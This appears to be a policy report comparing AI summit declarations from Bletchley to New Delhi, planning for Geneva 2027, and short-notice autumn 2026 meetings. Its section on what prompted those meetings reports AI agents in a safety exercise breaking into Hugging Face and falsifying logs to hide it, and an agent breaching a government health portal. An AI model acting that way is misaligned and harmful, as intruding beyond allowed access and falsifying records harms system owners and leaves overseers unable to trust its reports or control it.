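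How negotiators use their time also matters. *Good things come to those who wait* (2013) reports that people who waited longer to make the first offer exchanged more information beforehand and reached more creative agreements that better met both sides' interests. The effect appeared again in two experiments that controlled for the length of the negotiation, so longer talks alone don't explain it. A summit host with little lead time may have to circulate a draft declaration before it knows what other governments want. More time would let it consult them first, but it would gain little by sending out the same draft early and spending the extra months defending it.

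Negotiating about something further in the future may also help. In another set of experiments, people who did so made more offers that covered several issues at once. They were more willing to give way on what mattered least to them in exchange for what mattered most, and both sides did better. Governments might therefore find it easier to make such trades over a testing rule that starts in two years than over one that starts next month, even if they have the same number of weeks to write it.

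### What negotiators expect from deadlines

Negotiators are often wary of deadlines, partly because they misjudge whom a deadline affects. If no deal is possible after noon, both sides have until noon to reach one. Don Moore, then at Carnegie Mellon University, asked people to predict what a deadline would do. Even experienced negotiators expected a shared deadline to force concessions from them and help the other side, according to *Famous Negotiations Cases*, from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation.

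*Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines* (Moore, 2004) examines how the same mistake makes people hide their deadlines. A seller who must leave at noon and keeps quiet about it may face a buyer who plans to concede slowly all afternoon. If the buyer knew about the deadline, both would have reason to hurry. The Program on Negotiation's *Get Time on Your Side*, which summarizes Moore's research, adds that even an arbitrary final deadline can stop people stalling.

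Later work suggests the misjudgment does less harm than its name implies. Au and Lau (2015), in *Myopic perception of having a deadline in negotiations*, found that it disappeared when people rated the general influence of a deadline before estimating the price of a deal. In a second study, the researchers either encouraged or reduced the misjudgment before pairs negotiated under a tight deadline. This made no difference to how often the pairs failed to agree or to the final price.

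The case for revealing deadlines also rests partly on data that need an independent check. *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* reports that negotiators gained from disclosure whether or not they had good alternatives to a deal. Gino and Moore (2008) argued similarly in *Why Negotiators Should Reveal Their Deadlines*. Moore has since stated that Francesca Gino conducted the 2008 study and collected and analysed its data. His statement was for a project tracing who handled the data in Gino's joint papers, which was set up after she was accused of manipulating data in other work. She denies the allegations.

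Everyone knows a summit's opening date, so its hosts have little to hide about timing. Governments may still have private deadlines, such as the date by which a minister needs cabinet approval, and other governments can't plan around those unless someone mentions them.

### From students to sherpas

Students in most of these experiments bargain for themselves, whereas a sherpa answers to a head of government, several ministries and often an industry. Mosterd and Rutte (2000), in *Effects of time pressure and accountability to constituents on negotiation*, tested this difference directly. Their game had the payoffs of "chicken", in which each side wants the other to give way, but both get the worst result if neither does. Time pressure made people who negotiated only for themselves less competitive and more likely to agree, but it had the opposite effect on people who answered to constituents.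 This is probably the most useful laboratory result for summit planners, because it suggests that a tight deadline could harden positions among the people who write declarations. However, it is a single experiment, and its constituents were much simpler than a cabinet.

Sherpas can also settle on vaguer wording, which the students at Bilkent could not do. At a summit, the kind of disagreement that left 31% of the hurried pairs without an agreement would then lead to a missing or empty clause. Tight deadlines could therefore make declarations shallower without causing any summit to fail.

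Governments can postpone a clause or repay a favour, but students who bargain only once can't. Repeated rounds in a laboratory don't necessarily give them these options. In the registered follow-up by Bochet and colleagues, participants bargain 20 times but switch partners at random after each round, so they can learn how to bargain but have no continuing relationship to protect.

Most of these studies also involve only two people, while a summit text needs the consent of many governments. If each of 30 delegations has a 99% chance of accepting a draft, independently of the others, the chance that all accept is only 74%. Delegations do influence each other, but this calculation shows why failure rates among pairs are a poor guide to larger groups.

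Experiments and summits might be better compared by how many times the parties can respond to each other than by how long they have, because laboratory minutes can't be converted into months. If ministries need three weeks to comment on each draft, the 147 days before Bletchley allowed seven rounds of comments, and the 487 days before Geneva allow 23. Both figures are upper limits, because a host must first hire staff and choose an agenda.

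## The four summits compared: preparation and results

Later hosts had more time to prepare than Britain had before Bletchley, which allowed for more rounds of comments on their drafts, but the surviving documents suggest that they spent little of that time on the text. Their declarations covered more subjects and had more signatures. The shared wording on severe risks from frontier AI became more detailed between Bletchley and Seoul, shrank to almost nothing in Paris and disappeared in New Delhi.

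### Time, money and topics

When the Bletchley summit opened on 1 November 2023, governments already knew the next two hosts. South Korea would hold a summit within six months and France in about a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023). From Bletchley's opening, South Korea had 202 days to prepare and France had 467, about three months more than first estimated. Indian prime minister Narendra Modi announced the New Delhi summit roughly 370 days ahead, while in Paris for the French one.

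| Summit | Lead time | Cost | Agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 147 days | About 43 million Swiss francs | Safety of frontier AI |
| Seoul | 202 days | – | Safety, innovation, inclusivity |
| Paris | 467 days | €13 million, without security | Public interest, future of work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance |
| New Delhi | About 370 days | – | Seven pillars, including trustworthiness, human capital and energy efficiency |
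| Geneva | 487 days | About 6 million Swiss francs (planned) | Prosperity and progress; trustworthy, responsible and safe use |

The British and French costs come from UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), internal papers in which the Swiss communications and foreign ministries considered whether to host. The totals may not cover the same things, but Britain spent about seven times what Switzerland plans to spend and prepared in less than a third of the time. A rich government whose prime minister wants a summit can do a lot in five months, so lead time is only a rough measure of preparation.

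The number of official topics rose from one to three, then five, then seven. Each new host therefore had to prepare more subjects and cover them in a declaration that heads of government would still expect to be short.

### Who saw the drafts, and when

The declarations don't name their drafters, though the hosts' officials presumably wrote the first versions. Before Bletchley, Britain collected views from hundreds of British stakeholders and pressed leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, according to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website. James and Suleiman (2023) reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* that Britain published the declaration on the opening day, so the delegations must have settled nearly all of it before they arrived.

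Britain and South Korea co-chaired the Seoul summit. Leaders met on 21 May 2024 and ministers on 22 May, and each group issued its own text. The Swiss papers describe the event as more modest than Bletchley in scope and high-level attendance.

The preparation of the Paris and New Delhi texts is easier to follow because of European Union records. The EU's member governments have to agree before the European Commission can endorse a summit declaration on the Union's behalf, and the Council of the EU, where those governments meet, records each step.

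| Step inside the EU | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Commission announces that it intends to take part in the text | 83 days before opening | 32 days before |
| Officials from member governments meet | 27, 20 and 10 days before | 25 days before |
| Final or nearly final text circulates | 6 days before | 6 days before |
| Last recorded step towards approval | 4 days before | 2 days after opening, the day before leaders met |

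The Paris dates come from *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (Council of the EU, 2025) and the Council's record of the vote. The first two New Delhi dates come from *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (Council of the EU, 2026), and the last is the date of the ambassadors' meeting listed in *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (Council of the EU, 2026).

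France had 467 days to prepare, but the first draft that EU governments discussed came only 21 days before the final version. The Commission, which had permission to negotiate from 2 December 2024, and countries outside the EU may both have seen drafts before January. Still, the whole process in these records, from the Commission's first note to the vote, would have fitted into the 147 days before Bletchley.

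The late text left at least one government unsure what it was approving. According to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), the Council twice extended its written vote before all members approved the statement on the evening of 6 February. Italy added a note reserving its decision on joining a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", one of the statement's main initiatives, because it didn't have enough details.

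India's declaration barely changed in the days before it was published. The revised draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, matches the published text except for corrections to grammar, spelling, punctuation and headings. Fortune (2026) reported that observers widely expected the declaration on Friday 20 February, but it came out late on Saturday. By then the wording had been almost unchanged for eleven days, so India probably used the extra time to collect endorsements.

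Governments' own approval procedures seem to have moved the practical deadline for the wording to about a week before the opening. A host hoping for a breakthrough between leaders in the final session would find that many delegations no longer had permission to change the text. This doesn't look much like the laboratory deadline effect, in which people hold back their real offers until the last few seconds.

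The choice of date also affected attendance. The New Delhi summit coincided with Chinese New Year, and one participant described Chinese participation as "almost nonexistent", according to DeepLearning.AI's *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). China endorsed the declaration anyway, which was possible because the text was already finished. But one of the two leading AI powers was barely present for the informal discussions among leaders and officials.

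### Who signed and who refused

| Text | Countries | Other signatories | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28, later 29 | EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 | EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 | EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement | 58 in the first count | EU, African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
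| New Delhi Declaration | 86 at first, later 90 | EU, a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU. New Zealand joined almost a year later, on 23 October 2024.

In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). This larger group was the same as the one at Bletchley, except that Brazil, China and Ireland were missing and Mexico and New Zealand had joined.

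The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 signatory countries for the Paris statement on the closing day. A later article, HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, counted 64 signatories, including regional organisations. The United States and Britain refused to sign. A British government spokesperson complained that the statement offered too little of practical use on global governance. The American vice-president, JD Vance, promised in his summit speech that his government would do everything to defend its lead in AI.

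News reports put the number of endorsements of the New Delhi declaration at anywhere from 81 to 91, but the official figures differ only because they were published on different dates. On 21 February the declaration had 88 endorsements, from 86 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) also includes Colombia, which makes 92. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) gives 81 in its headline but 88 in its text, and puts the number of participating countries at about 118. Roughly a quarter of the countries that took part therefore did not endorse the declaration.

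The number of signatories tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi. Only these two summits produced a text that the United States, Britain and China all accepted, but the two texts have little else in common.

### The wording on severe risk

The declarations are easiest to compare subject by subject. The Seoul column below uses the ministers' statement because the leaders' declaration has no passage on severe risks. The Paris column uses the text in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which differs from the published version by a sentence about governance.

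| Subject | Bletchley | Seoul ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How bad the harm could be | "serious, even catastrophic" | "severe" | – | – |
| Weapons and attacks | Concern about biotechnology and cybersecurity | Help for non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons | – | – |
| Loss of control | Unintended problems of control | Evading oversight, deceiving people, replicating without permission | – | – |
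| Testing | Developers bear a strong responsibility | Credible external evaluations; shared testing guidelines | – | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
| Next step on severe risk | An international research network | Proposals for risk thresholds before Paris | – | – |
| Uses of the word "risk" | 18 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses of the word "frontier" | 8 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

The Bletchley Declaration used strong language about the danger but cautious language about the response. Governments resolved to cooperate to identify and understand frontier risks and "as appropriate act". Some version of "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" occurs five times in the text, each time allowing governments to do less. In a discussion of *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum that week, one reader graded the wording "maybe B+" and hoped enforceable agreements would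 follow.

At the Seoul summit, ministers went further and recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models. They also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. One threshold might be the ability to give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. The ministers aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

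That plan is the closest governments come in any of the declarations to a deep promise on severe risk. It sets a fairly definite task and a date, but ministers only "plan" to do the task and call the date an "ambition". No single government is responsible for the task, so each could wait for the others.

The Paris statement does not mention thresholds. Governments commended the earlier summits for their work on safety and noted the resulting voluntary commitments, including company pledges. The only risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", such as disinformation. Officials may have continued working on thresholds elsewhere, but leaders did not take them up at the summit.

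A clause in the 2026 New Delhi text closely follows one agreed at Bletchley in 2023, but it is weaker. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that better understanding of "these potential risks and of actions to address them is especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The later clause refers to security aspects instead of risks and omits actions to address them. The word "safety" does not appear in the New Delhi text.

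However, judging depth only by severe risk would be unfair to the later hosts. In Paris, a group of founding members launched the Public Interest AI Platform, and participants welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. They also reaffirmed their commitment to start the UN Dialogue and scientific panel on AI. Governments had already promised both in the Global Digital Compact, so the reaffirmation may not have required anything new.

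The New Delhi declaration refers to ten charters, networks, platforms, playbooks and similar products, at least one for each of the seven pillars. Working groups that India ran before the summit, one of them co-chaired by Switzerland, probably wrote much of this material. But governments mostly just "take note" of these products, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short text, which sets no task with a future date.

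### Did more preparation bring more depth?

Bletchley and Seoul had the shortest lead times and the strongest wording on severe risk, while Paris and New Delhi had much longer lead times and weaker wording. This is the opposite of the pattern expected if more preparation time led to stronger wording. With only four summits, though, the two with the shortest lead times would also have the strongest wording one time in six by chance alone.

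The pattern also reverses within each pair. Seoul had 55 more days of preparation than Bletchley and produced a more specific text. Paris had about 100 more days than New Delhi and said slightly more about safety. These comparisons are also weak evidence, but they suggest that preparation helps, especially the first, since Bletchley and Seoul had similar agendas and a host in common. Seoul could build on what Bletchley had settled, though, so its text may have been more specific because it came second.

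The short interval between summits, as well as the longer lead time, may have contributed to Seoul's better result. Ministers knew France would host next and used that summit as a deadline for the thresholds and the final version of an international scientific report. Governments at later summits didn't use the next one this way. The Paris statement lists several coming events, including a summit in Kigali and the AI for Good fair, but leaves out the New Delhi summit, and the New Delhi Declaration doesn't mention the Geneva summit. A summit sixteen months away could still serve as a deadline if governments gave one another something to finish by then.

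The larger difficulty is that a long lead time doesn't guarantee long preparation of the text. Hosts spend much of their time on the venue, security, sponsors, side events and, increasingly, the number of topics. The EU's records suggest that governments negotiated the Paris and New Delhi texts in weeks, even though the hosts had more than a year. A better test of whether preparation leads to deeper agreements would be a summit whose host circulated a demanding draft six months ahead and kept governments arguing about it. There is no evidence that this happened at any of the four summits.

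It's also possible that the work on severe risk moved out of the declarations. The Seoul leaders supported cooperation between AI safety institutes and, in a separate statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2024), affirmed the importance of working together on the science of AI safety. Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported plans for the institutes to meet in San Francisco later that year. Once a network of institutes exists, leaders have less need to repeat its technical agenda every year. This could explain a shorter passage on severe risk, but it doesn't explain well why a declaration would leave the subject out.

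### The host, the guest list and Washington

Among the explanations other than timing, the host's priorities fit the record best, because each summit's text followed its host's agenda. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, wanted Bletchley to draw attention to the security risks of rapidly improving AI. South Korea added two priorities, and its president and Sunak promoted all three in a joint opinion article before the Seoul summit. The Swiss ministries thought that France wanted to show how AI could serve the public interest and present itself as an innovative technology centre. India wanted developing countries to have wider access to AI.

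The timing supports this too. The Seoul texts of May 2024 already use the title "AI Action Summit" for the next meeting, so France had dropped the word "safety" six months before the American election. That makes it hard to attribute the change of subject to the new administration in Washington.

The change of US president may still have affected the details. EU governments discussed their first recorded draft of the Paris statement on 14 January 2025, six days before Donald Trump took office, and two more drafts afterwards. Comparing the three drafts would show whether the safety wording shrank from one to the next, but the Council's note gives only the meeting dates. The United States refused to sign the statement, so if the drafters did weaken the text to win its support, they did not succeed.

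New Delhi offers better evidence of American influence. The United States signed the declaration there, which relies on voluntary measures led by industry and doesn't mention risk, safety or governance. MeriTalk, which covers technology in the American government, interpreted the signing as evidence of a global shift towards voluntary safety measures. India may have chosen this wording to bring the United States back, or because it suited India's own agenda. Britain's decisions are harder to reconcile. It refused to sign the Paris statement, objecting that it lacked practical substance on global governance, but later signed the New Delhi declaration, which had less.

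Inviting more countries could also have weakened the wording, because each new government adds a possible objection. The increase from 28 countries at Bletchley to 90 in New Delhi fits this explanation, and so does the weaker text in Paris. Seoul doesn't fit it well, because ministers from 27 countries agreed to far more specific language on severe risk than the leaders of ten countries had the day before. The ministers' group also included Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, so developing countries don't seem to have blocked such language.

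The host's aims explain the summit texts better than the number of countries, or of great powers, that signed them. China's absence from the Seoul statement might have made it easier to agree on, but China had accepted Bletchley's reference to catastrophic harm six months earlier. The text then got weaker in Paris, where China signed and the United States did not.

These explanations can all be partly true. A host that wants a large and friendly summit will invite more countries, choose less divisive subjects and avoid wording that the US government dislikes. Large summits also take longer to organise, so longer lead times would then be a result of size and would have no effect of their own on the depth of what governments agree.

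### Geneva so far

Switzerland spent part of its lead time securing a year to host. At Bletchley, Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, expressed interest in hosting. In Paris he suggested a summit in Geneva in 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*. India got the 2026 summit, so Switzerland aimed for 2027.

Switzerland then had to win India's support, and other countries also wanted to host the 2027 summit. Swiss officials had been in close contact with India's since December 2024. Their draft budget of December 2025 set aside 130,000 francs for securing the event, including a stand and a Swiss reception in New Delhi.

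Officials meanwhile asked government offices and outside groups for possible topics and received more than 80 responses, but decided not to fix the agenda yet. They argued in the December paper that AI was changing so quickly that topics chosen then would very probably be out of date within months. They also wanted to take account of what happened in New Delhi. This is a sensible reason to wait, and it limits how much a long lead time can help any AI summit. Even a host that books a conference centre two years ahead can't usefully draft a clause on the capabilities of models that don't exist yet.

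The Swiss Federal Council set the summit's two priorities on 12 August 2026, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". In the same decision, it made Fabiola Gianotti, the delegate, responsible for recruiting senior participants and shaping possible results. By then, 174 of the 487 days between the New Delhi announcement and the summit had passed. The remaining 313 days were more than twice the total time Britain had to prepare.

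Around five working groups are supposed to make the concrete progress. According to a Swiss brochure for potential sponsors, they will start in September 2026 and produce results such as declarations or agreements before the summit. The draft budget gives them 85,000 francs for online meetings and one meeting each in Geneva. That is less than 2% of planned spending, while lunches and coffee breaks get 375,000 francs. The figure understates the effort because civil servants' salaries come from other budgets. But one meeting in person per group isn't much for governments whose positions differ widely at the start.

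Cost also influenced when the summit would be held and who would be invited. According to the ministries' papers, much of the saving depended on holding it directly before or after the AI for Good fair. The ministries recommended inviting ministers because heads of government would add several million francs in security and protocol costs. They accepted that leaders would attract more attention, but thought the difference would be smaller for Switzerland than for a country with a powerful president.

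Rösti has since given another reason. He described the focus on ministers responsible for AI as a way to have "concrete" discussions, according to cash.ch (2026), which also reported that Switzerland will invite representatives of the earlier host countries. He may be right, since an AI minister is more likely to know what a model evaluation involves, and Seoul's ministers did produce a more specific text than its leaders. But ministers can't make a difficult concession on their own authority as easily as a prime minister can, and the host's leader will have less personal prestige at stake.

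In September 2026, Rösti told a Swiss industry forum that he didn't want to promise too much but that "we don't want to negotiate anything unfinished". Blick (2026) reported that he wants a joint declaration in Geneva, which governments would develop further at the 2028 summit in the Emirates. His remark about unfinished negotiations could mean that officials should resolve the difficult questions before ministers arrive, or that the summit should leave out questions officials can't resolve. Leaving them out would make it easy to finish on time, but the text would be shallow.

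Rösti's view of regulation makes the second reading plausible. He wants as little regulation as possible and would let companies set most of their own standards for trustworthy AI. His government also wants the summit to promote Switzerland as a place for AI companies. But another Swiss aim fits a deeper agreement. In NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), Rösti speaks of establishing stable and effective processes for international dialogue, which the summit series lacks.

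Representatives from all six parliamentary groups in the National Council, the lower house of the Swiss parliament, called on the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the 2027 Geneva summit, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. They argued that being a good host isn't enough, and demanded more resources and an explicit goal of working towards verifiable results. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member, called extreme risks particularly urgent. Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party pointed to automated cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

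Meeting their demand for verifiable results wouldn't require a treaty. Ministers in Geneva could revive the thresholds from Seoul, name the governments responsible for a proposal and require them to publish it before the summit in the Emirates. If ministers assign such a task, Rösti's plan to continue the declaration in 2028 would suit it well.

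## Meetings called at short notice in autumn 2026

Seven months after the New Delhi summit and nine months before Geneva, leaders began dealing with frontier AI outside the summit schedule. Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal on 21 September 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron held a mostly remote meeting on 9 November, and Barbados and the United Nations held a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November. Each produced a text, and all three took place within 63 days, less than half the time Britain had to prepare for Bletchley. The Nordic appeal didn't come out of a formal meeting, but it belongs with the meetings leaders called within weeks because it responded to the same events.

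### What prompted them

During a safety exercise that summer, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Employees of AI companies added to the alarm in late July by asking governments to slow the industry down, as Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) reported. Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre said he and Finnish president Alexander Stubb launched their appeal because representatives of AI companies had expressed concern about their own systems, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

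### The Call for Control

Stubb and Støre published their appeal on the Monday of the UN General Assembly's opening week, when many heads of government were in New York. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, which is about a page long and makes three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
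- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

The last demand returns to the risk thresholds that ministers at Seoul had hoped to propose by February 2025. Nineteen months after that date, leaders were asking for a body to act on thresholds they still hadn't defined. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but the proposal was only to explore such an institution, which is far short of giving it inspectors.

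The demand for "mandatory" testing is also weaker than it sounds, because it is made to companies, which cannot make testing compulsory for their competitors. Governments can, but the demand addressed to them doesn't mention a testing law. The Call has no dates or penalties, and none of its endorsers promised to do anything specific at home.

Its first 22 endorsers represented 20 countries and the European Commission. They included both the president and the prime minister of Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. Support later grew to 32 states and the Commission. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the first list. South Korea, India and Switzerland were also missing, so the United Arab Emirates was the only past or future host of the summit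 series among the first endorsers.

Some critics thought the appeal too slow. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He said the EU and the US government could already hold developers liable under European legislation and laws against hacking (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, responded to the whole week of UN speeches. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), he asked every country to introduce licensing and liability at once and to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities.

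Governments can enforce their own laws while they negotiate, so Spielkamp's objection doesn't show that the Call did harm. But he identified a real gap. The endorsers didn't offer to use their existing powers sooner, even though doing so would have needed no negotiation with Washington or Beijing.

### The Paris Call

Macron's meeting brought together about 50 people, mostly by video. The leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone took part. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also joined, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and researchers such as Yoshua Bengio.

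The resulting declaration cites the UN Security Council's 23 September debate on AI, so its drafters must have finished it within the 47 days before the signing. They may have started before the debate, because the French presidency described the meeting as a continuation of talks between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June.

The Paris Call is longer and more detailed than the Nordic appeal. The text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains these promises, among others:

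| Who | What they promised | What weakens the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, researchers and developers | A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | It builds on existing frameworks, with no date for completion |
| All signatories | To publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and create a public repository | The signatories can decide what is sensitive |
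| Developers | To disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | No date or required level of detail |
| Developers | To support independent evaluation | Only "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements" |
| Developers | To build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use | Only for operations within their control |
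| Governments | To offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | No date or named authority |

The shutdown promise is probably the most useful of these. It covers models that a company is still training or using internally, which matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an exercise at the time. But like the companies' promise at Seoul, it required little of developers that already had a shutdown mechanism.

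The promise of "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" is harder to assess. It refers to standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so a developer in a country without any can keep the promise by doing nothing. On incident reporting, the signatories recognised "the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Developers also acknowledged the risk that users will remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, but they didn't promise a remedy. The signatories included Mistral AI and Hugging Face, whose businesses involve such models, which may explain the mild wording.

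Official versions of the text differ in small ways that suggest haste. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations. The Dutch government's list, published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one of the companies, Sakana AI. Leaders of those three countries had taken part, and no other participating country was missing from the Canadian list. The three countries may have signed overnight, or Dutch officials may have used a list of participants.

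The versions also differ on verification, meaning ways to check whether a party is doing what it promised. The French text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch one list verification among the areas that urgently need "tangible and immediate results", but the Canadian version omits the word from that sentence. The difference has little practical effect, because no version assigns anyone to check whether the signatories keep their promises.

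Support grew quickly after the meeting. By 23 November, Macron was reporting signatures from 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report carried by allAfrica. If each head of state or government represented a different country, the number of states had tripled in two weeks.

The first lists of signatories did not include the United States, although Bessent had taken part, or China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The EU had no official representative at the meeting, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (*ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*). The Commission had needed weeks to get member governments' approval before earlier summits, so it may not have had time to get approval to sign at a meeting called this quickly.

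CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. The text supports that criticism because, as Stanciuc pointed out, it contains no shared risk limits, so a developer whose model turned out to be dangerous would have to disclose the risk but wouldn't have to stop. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French government's communiqué gave no timetable for carrying out the promises and no sanctions for breaking them.

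The French government argued that companies had, for the first time, joined a declaration with their own commitments to a coordinated international response. Macron said he had secured "commitments from everyone" on independent evaluation, incident alerts and developers' responsibility (translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*, 2026), but "everyone" can't include the United States. Sixteen developers had already made safety promises at Seoul in 2024, so the new element in Paris was that companies and heads of government signed the same document. Unlike the companies at Seoul, those in Paris did not accept a deadline.

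Macron seems to have seen the enforcement problem. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit two weeks later, he argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they could sell in a market. That would give developers a strong reason to comply, since few would want to lose European customers. But France shares its market rules with the rest of the EU, so it would first have to persuade the other member governments.

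### The Bridgetown summit

The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety had over 250 participants and produced no negotiated agreement. According to Berliner Zeitung, the UN had said beforehand that the meeting wouldn't create uniform global rules. The newspaper described the final text as a political appeal by the hosts.

That appeal was for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that can't put these into practice alone. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he wanted compatible national approaches rather than a single model for every country. Governments with different laws may find such a framework easier to accept.

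Bridgetown was the only one of the three events to produce a deadline. Guterres urged governments to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). However, UN News quoted the hosts as calling on governments to "begin discussions", a much easier task that a government could claim to have completed by holding one meeting in October 2027.

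There is also nobody responsible for meeting the deadline. No government accepted it, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so he will be gone for almost eleven months of the twelve-month period. The Geneva summit will open 210 days after Bridgetown, a little over halfway through that period, and would be a good place to review a draft, but nobody has given it that role.

Small states got a hearing in Bridgetown that they seldom get elsewhere. Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in her country. She also wanted her government to be able to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, as a condition of buying them. This demand is more concrete than most in the summit declarations, and a country could write it into its purchasing contracts without waiting for a treaty. But a small customer has little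 bargaining power over a large developer, so the demand would carry more weight if many countries made it together.

Funding was the weakest part of the plan. Guterres has proposed a global fund to help countries build AI capacity, with about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the hosts' text names no donors. Participants also proposed that countries in the same region share pools of AI processors. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to support the appeal.

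### Washington, Beijing and the UN

The American absence was deliberate. On 22 September, the day after the Nordic appeal, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day, at the Security Council, his science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulatory body. He wanted governments to build their own expertise and limit cooperation to sharing best practices, as Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported.

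At the same session, the heads of two leading American developers asked for more. Amodei called for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and international reporting of serious incidents. Altman said labs in San Francisco shouldn't make the most important decisions alone. Britain and France wanted governments to play a larger role. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, so a simple dislike of international rules can't explain his government's absence from the Nordic and French texts. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the following week that the UN should have a central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

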